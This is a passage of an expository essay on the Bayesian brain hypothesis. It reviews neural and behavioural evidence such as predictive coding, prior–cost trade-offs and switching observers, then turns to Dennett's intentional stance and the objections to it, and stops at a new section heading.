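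This is some of the best evidence that the brain uses information about uncertainty rather than merely containing it. Contrast alone cannot explain the result, since the link held when the image stayed the same. Haefner and colleagues accept it as evidence that neurons represent posteriors, but not as evidence for a particular code, because any code would produce similar correlations. There is also some evidence of source invariance in people. *Contrast-related uncertainty is represented probabilistically in visual cortical activity* notes that earlier studies had mostly decoded spontaneous changes in uncertainty. Its experiment varied the contrast of striped patterns while a scanner measured activity in the visual cortex, and extended the earlier findings to uncertainty caused by contrast.

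A signal in the visual cortex can predict a choice without helping to cause it, for example if it arrives from areas where the decision has already begun to form. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* describes a way to test whether a signal contributes to the choice. The experimenters measured choice-related signals in four monkeys before and after inactivating nearby neurons. A similar experiment could show whether the uncertainty decoded from a monkey's neural activity affects its decisions.

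### The search for prediction errors

Predictive coding makes more specific claims about neurons, including that feedback from higher areas should reduce the activity it correctly predicts, leaving only errors to travel upwards. Haefner and colleagues classify predictive coding as a special case of the codes that represent a distribution by its parameters, and a limited one, because it usually gives each hidden cause a separate bell curve. Separate curves could not represent that an object is either small and near or large and far away. If predictive coding turned out to be wrong, the brain might still represent probabilities in another way. Finding error signals would not show that the brain represents probabilities, since a system can correct its errors without keeping track of its uncertainty.

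Some of the evidence for predictive coding comes from cells in the primary visual cortex that respond to a short bar but much less to a long one. In Rao and Ballard's model, long contours are common, so a higher area can predict the middle of a long bar from its ends, which leaves little error to signal. *Top-Down Inference in the Auditory System* cites an experiment in which silencing the signals from higher visual areas could abolish this effect. It also describes neurons in the visual cortex of rodents that respond to a predictable stimulus before it appears, probably because of signals from the front of the brain. These findings show that feedback shapes early vision, but many other theories also allow that.

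A more common method is to present a series of identical stimuli and then a different one, which usually produces a larger response. Gabhart, Xiong and Bastos (2025), in *Predictive coding: a more cognitive process than we thought?*, caution that the larger response does not necessarily indicate a predictive code. Neurons adapt to repetition, so a new stimulus may produce a strong response because it activates cells that have not adapted.

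A better test uses patterns of stimuli. Suppose a person hears many groups of four tones, three low and then one high, and learns to expect the high tone. If a group then ends with a fourth low tone, predictive coding implies a large error because the tone is unexpected, whereas adaptation implies a weak response because the tone repeats the ones before it. Gabhart and colleagues report that brain-imaging studies of this kind have been consistent with predictive coding. But imaging pools the activity of many neurons, so it can't show whether the errors arise in particular cells in the upper layers of the sensory cortex, as the theory holds. As their title suggests, Gabhart and colleagues think this kind of prediction may be a more cognitive process than the standard theory assumes.

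Westerberg and Roelfsema are more critical of predictive coding in their review *Hierarchical interactions between sensory cortices defy predictive coding* (2025; in the February 2026 issue of *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*). They compare the theory with recordings of how areas of the sensory cortex interact during perception and shifts of attention. They argue that the usual patterns differ from those predictive coding implies, and that a group of alternative theories, which they call BELIEF, fits them better.

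Attention shows why the disagreement is hard to settle. Paying attention to an object typically strengthens the responses of neurons that represent it. This is hard to explain with a theory in which feedback cancels expected activity. Supporters can reply that attention increases the precision of prediction errors, which amplifies them. The reply is coherent, but it allows feedback to either weaken or strengthen a response. Researchers would need to establish the precision independently of the response it is supposed to explain to test this reply.

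Recordings also raise doubts about whether each level of the hierarchy computes its own error, as it does in Rao and Ballard's model. *Predictive learning shapes the representational geometry of the human brain* reports that individual brain regions carried only part of the information about an error, and that much of it emerged from interactions between regions. *The neural dynamics of feedforward and feedback interactions in predictive processing* (Vinck, Uran and Canales-Johnson, 2022), a review of the evidence, calls for revising another popular idea, that sensory signals travel up the hierarchy in fast gamma rhythms while predictions travel down in slower alpha and beta rhythms.

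Defenders have responded partly by changing the theory. In *Where is the error?*, Mikulasch, Rudelt and colleagues accept that the classic version is hard to reconcile with what is known about single neurons. They propose that the errors are voltages in dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its inputs, which would make separate error neurons unnecessary. If they are right, a failure to find such neurons is much less damaging to the theory. But the theory would also be harder to refute with recordings of spikes alone, and experimenters would have to measure the voltages in the dendrites. Rao has moved further from the 1999 model. In *A sensory–motor theory of the neocortex* (2024), he proposes that every area of the cortex estimates both states and actions, and that feedback modulates the activity of lower areas.

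Critics and defenders of predictive coding have also begun to plan experiments together. *Neural mechanisms of predictive processing*, by Aizenbud, Audette and colleagues, has Westerberg and Bastos as co-authors, as well as Mikulasch and Vinck. They agree that feedback and inhibitory neurons shape responses to unexpected stimuli, but findings about which layers of the cortex matter conflict between the senses, and the hierarchy seems to differ between species. They propose to record from mice and primates when a sequence changes unexpectedly, when a movement has the wrong sensory result, and when an expected stimulus does not arrive. If predictive coding is a general method the cortex uses, the same circuits should handle all three cases.

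## What behaviour can show about Bayesian inference

Researchers have not yet established from neural recordings how neurons represent probabilities, so the evidence for the Bayesian brain is still mainly behavioural. They usually look for a prior, a likelihood and a cost function that together reproduce what people or animals do. But very different combinations can reproduce the same behaviour equally well.

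### Two animals that always choose alike

Suppose an animal earns a reward for going to the side where a stimulus has appeared, and nothing for going to the other side. An ideal observer goes right if the probability of the right, times the value of the reward there, exceeds the same product for the left. By Bayes' rule, this condition becomes

[P(right)/P(left)] × [P(evidence|right)/P(evidence|left)] × [value of right/value of left] > 1

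In words, the prior odds times the likelihood ratio times the value ratio must be greater than 1.

One animal expects the stimulus on the right 80% of the time, so its prior odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the right, and it values the two rewards equally. Another thinks the two sides are equally likely but values the reward on the right four times as much as the one on the left. Both go right unless the evidence favours the left by more than 4 to 1. They therefore make the same choice on every trial, and a researcher cannot tell them apart by running more trials. A researcher who assumes that both animals value the rewards equally will attribute a prior of 0.8 to each and get a perfect fit for both.

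The problem also arises with more than two options. The expected cost of an action depends on the prior times the likelihood times the cost, summed over the possible states. If a modeller doubles the prior for one state and halves the cost of every error made in that state, the best action stays the same. (Rescaling the priors so that they add up to 1 affects every action equally.)

Confidence might distinguish the two cases. After evidence that favours neither side, the first animal should be 80% sure of the right-hand side and the second only 50% sure. This test would help in people only if their confidence reflected their priors. Whether it does is debated, and an experiment that Goris describes in *Perceptual confidence seems blind to prior information* suggests that it may not.

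The experimenter could also distinguish the two animals by replacing both rewards with new ones of equal value. The second animal should stop favouring the right as soon as it notices the change, while the first should carry on as before. Doubling the reward on the left would not distinguish them, because it would shift both animals' choices by the same amount.

### Fitting models after the fact

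Critics have long complained that Bayesian modellers have too much freedom. Mangalam summarises two of these critiques. Jones and Love argued in 2011 that the models have too few constraints and often neglect mechanisms. In 2012, Bowers and Davis warned that many of the models are too flexible to refute, because researchers adjust parameters after seeing the data instead of making predictions that could fail.

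Thomas Griffiths and colleagues replied in 2012. Rahnev and Denison note in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (2018) that they were among several prominent Bayesian theorists who said they were not trying to demonstrate that people are optimal. In *The Bayesian brain*, Rahnev cites them for the view that such models belong to Marr's top level and do not commit the modeller to any claim about the brain. On this view, optimality is a working assumption. The modeller asks which prior, likelihood and cost function would make the behaviour sensible, and so learns what problem the person is solving.

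This is a reasonable use of a model, but a researcher who defends a model on these grounds can't also offer it as evidence that the brain runs a Bayesian algorithm. This defence also leaves the trade-off between prior and loss function unresolved. Someone who attributes a prior of 0.8 to the second animal has misdescribed the problem it is solving, which is a mistake even at Marr's top level.

The critics' complaint is partly justified for Weiss and colleagues' prior for slow motion and Körding and Wolpert's estimates of visual uncertainty, because the researchers chose or fitted these to suit the behaviour they were explaining. Mangalam also applies it to Ernst and Banks's study of sight and touch, but this seems wrong. Ernst and Banks based their predictions on people's behaviour with each sense alone, so the predictions could have turned out to be false.

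### Mangalam's decisive experiment

Mangalam argues that supporters of the hypothesis have four ways to defend it against contrary evidence. They can adjust the prior, call the inference suboptimal, say only that the brain behaves as if it were Bayesian, or move the claim to another level of analysis. In one of Mangalam's examples, recordings from single cells in a high-level visual area of macaques did not show the weaker responses to repeated stimuli that researchers had expected from predictive coding. Supporters answered that the process might operate at a different scale, or only in certain tasks. Mangalam similarly complains that Bayesian models of schizophrenia explain its symptoms by faulty weighting of priors and sensory signals, but rarely predict which patients will have which symptoms.

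To rule out these ways of avoiding refutation, Mangalam proposes an experiment on animals that have learned explicit probabilities, for example that 80% of stimuli will be bright and 20% dim. Before it starts, supporters would have to register which group of neurons encodes the prior, which encodes prediction errors, and how precision changes their firing. They would also have to commit to one form of approximate inference and a fixed prior for each condition, and they couldn't appeal to another level afterwards. The experimenters would then record from both groups while varying the prior and the reliability of the signal. If the neurons did not respond as predicted, Mangalam would regard the strong form of the hypothesis as refuted.

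These conditions are sensible, and adopting them would improve many behavioural studies. But a failure would refute much less than Mangalam suggests. It could not count against the claim that behaviour matches Bayesian inference, because that claim is not about neurons. A failure to find separate cells for prediction errors would count mainly against predictive coding.

Supporters also disagree about which brain areas encode the posterior. *An Information-Theoretic Framework For Optimizing Experimental Design To Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes* (2026) describes two possibilities. Early sensory areas may encode only the likelihood and leave the posterior to later areas, or they may receive the prior through feedback and encode the posterior themselves. No targeted experiment had yet tested the two directly against each other. Findling and colleagues could decode a prior from dozens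 of regions in the mouse brain, so failing to find one in a single predicted region would not show that the brain lacks a prior.

One of Mangalam's predictions looks mistaken. Mangalam writes that in a Bayesian brain, the cells that encode the prior should shift immediately to match the updated posterior. But if the experimenter only blurs the signal, the prior for that trial should stay the same and only the posterior should change.

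In an imaginary dialogue, Mangalam has a Bayesian theorist reply that the framework is broad but that specific models can fail, as Friston and colleagues say of the free energy principle. This seems right, so researchers have to test the models one at a time. Mangalam concedes that the criticism applies most strongly to loosely specified models. Mangalam prefers alternatives that explain behaviour through the interaction of brain, body and surroundings, without inference, but accepts that getting tightly constrained predictions from them "remains an open challenge".

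### How far people fall short

Behaviour can also count against the hypothesis. Rahnev and Denison reviewed eight kinds of suboptimal perceptual decision, including badly placed or unstable thresholds for choosing an answer, poor trade-offs between speed and accuracy, inappropriate confidence, and wrong weights for different signals. They defined optimal decisions as those of an observer with Gaussian noise who adopts the experimenter's prior and costs and applies the best decision rule.

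In one reanalysed dataset, 17 people judged whether a striped pattern tilted clockwise or counterclockwise. Each person completed four sessions of 480 trials. In 57 of the 68 sessions, the participant gave one answer significantly more often than the other, and individual biases were fairly stable from day to day. Group averages can hide these biases because some people favour clockwise and others counterclockwise.

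Such biases may reduce accuracy very little. Over 480 trials, a bias is statistically significant if a person gives one answer 55% of the time. If the noise is Gaussian and equal for both tilts, a bias of that size would lower the accuracy of someone who could have been right 77.3% of the time to about 77.0%. People would find it hard to notice such a small loss from experience.

It is also hard to tell which part of the standard model has failed. Rahnev and Denison suggest that people who favour one answer may be falling back on it when they are unsure, which would be a poor decision rule. But if one stimulus produces more variable responses in the brain than the other, favouring one answer could be optimal. When asked whether a faint signal is present, some people may feel that a false report is like lying, and so have a different cost function from the one the experimenter assumed. Rahnev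 and Denison conclude that researchers should stop asking whether people are optimal and instead build detailed models of how they decide.

Some reports of suboptimality may come from an unfair standard. *Central tendency biases must be accounted for*, a study of how people combine two signals, warns that extra noise in people's responses can lead researchers to calculate an "optimal" precision that nobody could reach. Modellers often assume that cost depends on the square of the error, but Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf (2026) present evidence in *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs* that people also count the effort of responding. Someone who accepts a slightly larger error to save effort may look irrational to a researcher whose model ignores effort.

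*The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives* (Yeon and Rahnev, 2020) reports a finding that is harder to explain away. In four experiments, people chose among several alternatives instead of two. Yeon and Rahnev's models indicated that most of the information in the sensory representation never reached the decision stage. If they are right, that stage does not work with a full probability distribution, even if earlier stages carry one.

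### Blending or switching

The averages that researchers usually report can also hide how people reach their answers. Suppose a person expects dots to move towards 0°, the evidence points to 60°, and the expectation and evidence are equally strong. A Bayesian who blends the two will give answers clustered around 30°. Someone who picks one at random each time will also average 30°, but about half their answers will be close to 0° and the other half close to 60°.

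In *A Switching Observer for Human Perceptual Estimation*, Laquitaine and Gardner (2018) looked at the whole distribution of people's answers in a motion task. Chan (2023) describes the task in *Investigation of switching thresholds in the Switching Observer model*. Twelve people gave more than 83,000 answers. On each trial, 6%, 12% or 24% of the dots moved in the same direction and the rest moved randomly. The common direction had the same average in every block of trials, but its standard deviation was 10°, 20°, 40° or 80°, depending on the block. People turned a dial to show the direction they had seen, and then saw the correct one.

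In Laquitaine and Gardner's experiment, the average and spread of people's answers agreed very well with a basic Bayesian model. But the answers formed two clusters, one near the prior and one near the evidence, whereas the model predicted a single cluster between them. A model that switches between relying on the prior and relying on the evidence fitted better than the basic model and several other Bayesian ones. In the switching model, the chance of relying on the prior equals the prior's share of the combined strength of prior and evidence. This makes the answers nearly optimal on average, although the model never multiplies a prior by a likelihood.

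Chan's reanalysis of five of the participants gave a less clear-cut result. The two clusters were obvious in one person when the evidence was weakest and the prior broadest, but much less obvious in another, for whom the models were hard to tell apart. A hybrid model, in which people sometimes blend the prior with the evidence and sometimes switch between them, fitted best by a small margin.

People do not seem to switch in every task. *Different types of uncertainty in multisensory perceptual decision making* tested for switching between two senses and estimated that people did it on only about a fifth of trials. The improved thresholds that Ernst and Banks measured also suggest blending. People may blend two present signals without doing the same for a signal and a learned expectation.

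### When approximation becomes an excuse

Some theorists see Laquitaine and Gardner's two clusters as a sign of approximate inference. *Fractional neural sampling as a theory of spatiotemporal probabilistic computations* describes a model circuit of spiking neurons in which a moving patch of activity stands for the perceived direction. The circuit samples possible directions, which produces two clusters like those in the experiment. The model also makes new predictions that further experiments can test.

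Errors can also come from a wrong model of the task. Someone who has learned the wrong prior can make errors even if they combine it perfectly with the evidence, and these are hard to distinguish from the errors of someone who combines the right prior with the evidence badly. *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* calls this difficulty a major problem for the field. Experimenters can partly avoid it by displaying the prior on the screen, so that people don't have to learn or remember it. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* also distinguishes a fundamentally wrong strategy from a correct one that people carry out imprecisely, and argues that several earlier reports of suboptimality could not separate the two.

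All of these explanations are legitimate, but they explain nothing when the researcher chooses the approximation to match the errors. An observer might, for example, draw a few samples from the posterior and report their average. The expected squared error is then twice the optimal value with one sample and 25% above it with four. If a researcher estimates the number of samples from one task and uses it to predict errors in another, the prediction can fail. But if the researcher estimates it again for every task, the number is just another measure of people's errors in that task.

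The same applies to priors. If an animal's bias changes from day to day, a modeller can give it a new prior each day and fit every session. These fits explain the bias only if something else, such as a change in how often the stimulus appears on each side, predicts each new prior. Later sections describe theorems on how far this freedom extends to beliefs and goals in general.

### Measuring the prior and changing the task

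The best way to limit this freedom is to measure part of the model separately, as Wei and Stocker did when they took their prior from natural images. Even then, a prior that matches the world may not be the one a person uses. The journal *eLife* noted in its assessment of *Bayesian causal inference unifies perceptual and neuronal processing of center-surround motion* that independent evidence for the model's prior and likelihood would strengthen the work.

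Trials with no stimulus can provide some evidence of this kind. *Autistic traits, but not schizotypy, predict increased weighting of sensory information* describes a task in which people watch moving dots and quickly learn which directions are most frequent. They detect these directions more easily and see faint motion as closer to them than it is. When there are no dots, they sometimes still report motion, mostly in the frequent directions. This suggests that the expectation exists apart from any particular stimulus, but it doesn't show that people blend it with the evidence, because someone who switched between the two would make the same false reports.

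Transfer tests are more demanding, because they check whether people can immediately combine a prior learned in one setting with a new likelihood or cost. Suppose people learn that a target's position has a variance of 4 around the centre of a screen, while locating it with a cue that also has a variance of 4. They should learn to go halfway from the centre to the cue. In a separate task without this prior, they become familiar with a sharper cue with a variance of 1. When the experimenter combines the sharper cue with the old prior, a Bayesian should immediately go 80% of the way from the centre to the cue. Someone who has only learned to go halfway will keep doing so until feedback shows that it no longer works. The experimenter should therefore withhold feedback or look at the earliest trials.

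Changing the costs provides a similar test. In *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, Sohn and Jazayeri (2021) used "metamers", which are different combinations of prior and cost for which the same responses are optimal, like those of the two animals. If an experimenter replaces one combination with another, a person who has learned only the responses has nothing to relearn, but a person who represents the prior and cost separately has to update both, and may respond differently until they have done so. The results supported a Bayesian strategy when people estimated intervals of time, but not when they had to adapt their reaches to a rotation of what they saw.

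The behavioural evidence is therefore mixed, but some of it goes beyond curve-fitting. Schutt, Yoo and colleagues (2023) think there is strong evidence that people take account of both prior information and sensory uncertainty. In Ernst and Banks's experiment, for example, people rapidly reweighted sight and touch, which a fixed habit could not explain, although this involved no learned prior.

### Near-optimal networks with no Bayesian design

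Behaviour that is close to optimal in many conditions may have come from an ordinary learning process. Orhan and Ma (2016), in *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback*, trained simple artificial networks on nine tasks that researchers use to study Bayesian inference, including combining two signals, inferring whether signals share a cause, and tracking a changing quantity. The inputs imitated noisy neurons and varied in reliability from trial to trial. Orhan and Ma did not build Bayes' rule into the networks or give them probabilities, only the correct answer after each trial.

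The networks still came close to the best possible performance. The example of the animal waiting for a stimulus shows why this can happen. After faint evidence, the stimulus is on the right 73% of the time. Suppose a network gives a number after this evidence and then receives the correct answer, 1 for right or 0 for left. The number with the smallest average squared error is 0.73, which is the posterior probability that the stimulus is on the right. A network that reduces its squared error will therefore move towards the Bayesian answer.

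This does not mean that the networks memorised a list of responses. Orhan and Ma took a network that had learned to combine two signals, froze its middle layer, and connected it to a new network that had to combine those signals with a third. The new network performed close to the optimum. It could do so only if the frozen layer carried information about how reliable the first two signals were, even though the original task had required only a best estimate.

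The networks also passed a limited transfer test. Orhan and Ma trained one network on just 50 examples, in which its two inputs were either both weak or both strong, then tested it on inputs of unequal strength. It gave more weight to the stronger input, by roughly the right amount, and its typical error was only 10.9% above the optimum. It did well partly because the best way to combine two inputs hardly changes when both become stronger together, so the network had less to learn than it might seem. Orhan and Ma did not test whether it could combine a prior it had already learned with a new loss function.

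Near-optimal behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the brain stores priors and likelihoods separately and multiplies them in a dedicated step. It is better evidence that something inside the system tracks uncertainty, because Orhan and Ma's comparison models that did not take reliability into account did much worse on most tasks. The networks also weaken Mangalam's objection that computing with probabilities would take more energy and neural machinery than a brain has available, since the main simulations used only 200 units in the middle layer. But the tasks involved few variables, and the training algorithm in its standard form is not biologically realistic.

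Orhan and Ma also compared the networks with monkey and human learners on a task of sorting stimuli into two arbitrary categories. They gave a network the same sequence of trials as one monkey and tuned its learning rate to match the monkey's progress. The network also reproduced the order in which two rules of thumb best described the monkey's choices. People learned faster than the networks, perhaps because they had received instructions and seen examples beforehand. Orhan and Ma acknowledge that a network of this kind would need complete retraining if an experimenter changed the target in a visual search or the length of a delay in a memory task, whereas people adjust to such changes effortlessly.

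## How the intentional stance explains behaviour

Different combinations of prior and cost function can explain the same behaviour, and so can different combinations of belief and desire. A man's standing under a tree is evidence that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and evidence that he wants to stay dry only if he believes the tree will shelter him. Asking him helps only if he wants to tell the truth. Dennett described this circle in 1971 and argued that observers escape it by assuming that people generally have the beliefs and desires they ought to have in their circumstances. Bayesian modellers often choose a prior to fit what an animal has already done, whereas someone who takes the intentional stance can work out a person's beliefs and desires before the person has done anything.

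### The procedure

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes how an observer uses the intentional stance to predict a system's behaviour. The observer decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. The observer next works out which desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in the light of its beliefs.

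Dennett's rule for beliefs is that an observer should attribute to a system all the truths that its experience has made available and that are relevant to its interests. Suppose a passenger waiting at a station hears a loudspeaker announce that the train to Leeds will leave from platform 4 instead of platform 1. The observer attributes to the passenger the belief that the train will leave from platform 4. The passenger could also have worked out what proportion of the people around them wear glasses, but the observer attributes no belief about this because the passenger has no interest in it.

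To work out a person's desires, the observer starts with what nearly everyone wants, such as survival, food, comfort and freedom from pain, and adds whatever the person believes will help them get these things. The passenger has bought a ticket to Leeds, so they presumably have a reason to go there and want to catch the train. The observer therefore predicts that they will walk to platform 4.

If the announcement was wrong, the passenger now has a false belief. Dennett's rule does not cover false beliefs, so each one needs a special explanation, which will itself consist mostly of true beliefs. In this case, the passenger correctly believes that the loudspeaker said platform 4 and that such announcements are usually right. Strange or very specific desires also need an explanation, often that the person has expressed them. Nobody would guess that a diner wanted a two-egg mushroom omelette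 and half a bottle of chilled white Burgundy unless the diner had ordered them. Dennett thought that having to put desires into words often makes them more precise, so he warned against assuming that all beliefs and desires are like sentences stored in the head.

The observer begins by assuming that the system is perfectly rational and lowers this estimate when the system falls short. A perfectly rational passenger would believe the infinitely many things that follow from their beliefs. In practice, the observer only has to assume that the passenger will reach the few conclusions that matter at the moment, such as that they need to leave platform 1.

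The procedure also works on a chess program, whose move the observer predicts by looking for the best one. Dennett noted that the best move may depend on information the program has besides the position and the rules, for example that its opponent cannot see four moves ahead. There may also be several good moves. But if only six of 40 legal moves have any merit and the program plays one of them, a random guess among the six will be right one time in six instead of one in 40.

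A thermostat needs only a few beliefs and desires. It believes that the room is too cold, wants it to be warmer, and believes that the boiler will warm it, so it turns the boiler on. An observer could predict all three systems in other ways:

| | Physical stance | Design stance | Intentional stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | The state of every particle in their body and surroundings | How the parts of the nervous system work, as when a doctor predicts a knee jerk | They believe that the train leaves from platform 4 and want to catch it |
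| Chess program | The voltages in the computer's circuits | The instructions in the program | It has information about the position and its goal is checkmate |
| Thermostat | How far a metal strip bends as it cools | The strip is a switch that closes below the set temperature | It believes that the room is too cold and wants it warmer |

An observer who takes the design stance needs less information than one who takes the physical stance, but has to assume that every part works properly. The intentional stance usually requires even less information, but the observer also has to assume that the design is good. When these assumptions fail, the observer has to go back to a more detailed description. For instance, an observer needs physics to predict what an alarm clock will do when someone fills it with liquid helium.

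### What makes something a believer

In 1971, Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. The definition does not require the system to really have any, so he dismissed doubts about whether a chess computer really has beliefs. Ten years later he made the stronger claim that being a true believer is nothing more than being "a system whose behavior is reliably and voluminously predictable via the intentional strategy". Such a system believes a particular thing if that belief is part of the most predictive interpretation of its behaviour.

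The number of predictions that the intentional stance supports matters as much as their reliability. The thermostat's beliefs and desires support the same one or two predictions all winter. The passenger's beliefs and desires support many more, such as what they will do if the train is cancelled, if a stranger asks them the way to Leeds, or if they notice that they have left their bag on platform 1.

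Dennett held that belief is perfectly objective, but that an observer can detect it only by adopting the intentional stance. His position draws on two views of belief. On one common view, having a belief is like having a virus, in that it is a fact about what is inside a person and outsiders can only make more or less educated guesses about it. Another view is that it is more like having style, which depends partly on who is judging. Combining the two sounds contradictory, and Dennett later defended his position by explaining what it takes for a pattern to be real.

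### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) used six images, each with ten rows of 90 black or white dots. His program gave every image the same five black bars by printing ten black dots, then ten white dots, and so on along each row. It also added random noise, in amounts that varied between images. The bars were impossible to see in the noisiest image.

Sending such an image by listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. According to Dennett, the image contains a real pattern if there is a shorter description of it, whether or not anyone can find that description. He based this on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, under which a series is random if nothing much shorter than the series itself can specify it.

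Suppose describing the bars takes 50 bits. Ten bits are enough to identify any one dot, so each exception adds 10 bits to the description.

| Dots that break the pattern | Bars plus exceptions | Listing every dot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 bits | 900 bits |
| 9 (1%) | 140 bits | 900 bits |
| 45 (5%) | 500 bits | 900 bits |
| 90 (10%) | 950 bits | 900 bits |

With 90 exceptions, this method no longer saves anything, but there are more compact ways to specify which dots are wrong. The best of them would still need only about 780 bits to describe the image if a quarter of the dots were wrong. If half were wrong, the image would be indistinguishable from random dots, so mentioning the bars would save nothing. The website Geometry Matters shows the same effect in ordinary image files. Six checkerboard images, each 65 KB before compression, compress to 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB as the noise increases.

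People can often ignore the exceptions to a pattern and still predict well enough. Dennett imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on what the next dot will be. If Jones relies on the bars and a quarter of the dots don't fit them, he will win 75 of every 100 £1 bets at even odds, for a profit of £50. Brown has found a complicated regularity in what Jones treats as noise, and wins 95 of every 100 bets, for a profit of £90. But if Brown's calculations take so long that Jones can place three bets for every one of Brown's, Jones will make more money. Dennett concluded that both patterns are real. Scientists also give up some accuracy for ease when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's, because it is accurate enough for their purposes.

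Dennett thought that beliefs and desires are a pattern of this kind, and used the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life to illustrate how much effort they can save. The game is played on a grid of squares that are either on or off. At each step, a square with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a square with exactly two stays as it was, and every other square goes off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the grid perfectly. But some groups of squares travel across the grid, and mathematicians have proved that someone could in principle build a general-purpose computer out of them. That computer could run a chess program. Dennett cites an estimate that a self-copying version would need about ten trillion squares, which would fill a screen three kilometres wide if each square were a millimetre across.

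An observer predicting this machine's next move from the rule would have to update trillions of squares hundreds of thousands of times. Someone who knew that it was playing chess could instead work out White's best move and predict that. This would be far easier, but the prediction would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray squares might drift into the machine and break it.

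### What the Martians would miss

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that Dennett's criterion makes belief depend on the observer. Suppose Martians could predict everything people do from physics alone. They would not need the intentional stance to predict people, just as an engineer does not need it to predict a thermostat. It seems to follow that people have beliefs from a human point of view but not from a Martian one.

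Dennett replied that observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but that how well it would work is an objective fact about the system. The Martians might predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But they might not see that countless other movements, even another person's, would have had the same effect on the market. These movements belong together because each is a way of ordering 500 shares, not because of any physical feature that only they share.

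In another of his examples, a Martian and a human listen to Mrs Gardner on the telephone. She asks whether the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells them to buy a bottle of wine on the way and drive carefully. The human predicts that a car will arrive within an hour with two people in it, one carrying a bottle. The human's success would look like magic to the Martian, which makes the same prediction only after calculating the path of every vehicle along the route, including one that would have hit the car if it had not slowed down at a junction.

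Dennett's much simpler example of an imaginary mouse supports the same point. The mouse has learned to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose to get food. If it had learned only a series of movements, it would jab at the air when an experimenter moved the bar an inch further away. An observer who thinks the mouse wants food and believes the bar will provide it would expect the mouse to take a fifth step.

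The observer still has some choice. Dennett describes two people, again called Brown and Jones, who attribute different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Both make good predictions over the long run, but they sometimes disagree, even about matters of life and death. When Jones gets one of these wrong, he can treat the error as noise, as Brown did after wrongly predicting what Ella would order for dinner. If neither predicts better overall, Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which beliefs are really hers.

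This is a large concession, but how much it matters depends on how often such ties occur. In 1981, Dennett had thought that they hardly mattered in practice for people, because human behaviour is so rich. Similarly, the longer a coded message is, the less likely it is that two unrelated ways of decoding it will both make sense. Mathematical versions of the stance, described in a later section, give reasons to be less confident.

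### Lecterns, apple trees and lightning

The criterion may also apply to too many things. Someone could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett replied that this belief and desire add no predictive power, because the observer already knew that the lectern would do nothing and made them up to fit.

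Other examples are harder to dismiss. Dennett mentions gardeners who choose apple varieties that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, and an electrician who told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best. These ways of talking are useful. Dennett called them part of a motley assortment of serious attributions, metaphors and outright frauds, but he thought that sorting the real believers from the rest would be endless.

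Daniel Dennett argued that belief is a matter of degree. A thermostat's belief is not really about heat, since the same device could regulate the water level in a tank if it were connected to different parts. But suppose engineers give it an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. It then becomes much harder to find another job that its internal states would suit. People have so many connections with their surroundings that substituting almost any different surroundings would change their internal states. On this view, beliefs gradually become more specific, and there is no point at which a device acquires its first real one.

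In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggested a stricter test, called the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sights, sounds and smells. A physiologist would probably find nothing common to all these episodes that is absent from the rest of the animal's behaviour. Saying that the animal wants food unites them. In a thermostat, one simple mechanism already accounts for every response, so attributing a desire unites nothing. Bennett's test gives more intuitive results than Dennett's, but applying it requires knowing something about the mechanism, whereas Dennett's depends only on behaviour.

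### Mistakes in reasoning

People are not perfectly rational, and Stephen Stich argued in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (1981, reprinted 2011) that the intentional stance cannot account for this. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives a customer two cents too little in change, the natural explanation is that he is not very good at sums, not that he is a cheat or thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents. An astronaut might send a spacecraft into a spin because he forgot to allow for the gravity of an asteroid he could see through the window. Everyone understands these explanations, but an ideally rational agent would never miscalculate or forget.

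Dennett argued in 1971 that when a prediction fails, observers first check whether the person lacked some information or had an unexpected goal. If the person remains unpredictable, the observers give up the intentional stance and adopt the design stance. He compared irrational beliefs to illegal moves in chess. If weak players make an average of three illegal moves a game without noticing, this does not mean they are playing a different game whose rules allow three. In *True Believers*, he added that when people contradict or deceive themselves, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe, just as there may be no correct wiring diagram for a partly melted amplifier.

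Stich thought that this was true only of baffling mistakes. In one of his examples, Otto's job is to order an evacuation when a red light flashes. If Otto says that he saw the light and remembered the instruction, but that it never occurred to him to order the evacuation, people will suspect that he is hiding something. In another example, an engineer called Oscar failed to see that his data implied an equation showing the danger, but the theorem connecting the two was not proved until six months after the accident. Oscar was not ideally rational either, but people have no trouble saying what he believed. Stich suggested that people interpret others by imagining themselves in the same position, with their own limitations.

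He also criticised the idea that evolution guarantees rationality. Natural selection favours beliefs that help an animal survive and reproduce, and these can be false. If an animal falls ill after eating one kind of food and then avoids everything that resembles it, it may have many false beliefs about what is poisonous, but it will be safer than an animal that keeps experimenting.

Dennett's argument about real patterns gives him a better reply than he had in 1981, because a pattern can be real despite some noise. This reply works well for occasional slips but less well when many people make the same mistake, as they do in some laboratory reasoning tasks. Such mistakes are predictable, so a description that includes the tendency to make them will be shorter than one that lists each as an exception. By Dennett's own standard, the best description of people will often include their flaws.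 His instruction to start with perfect rationality and revise it downwards allows for this, but it doesn't specify which flaws to expect.

### A giant look-up table

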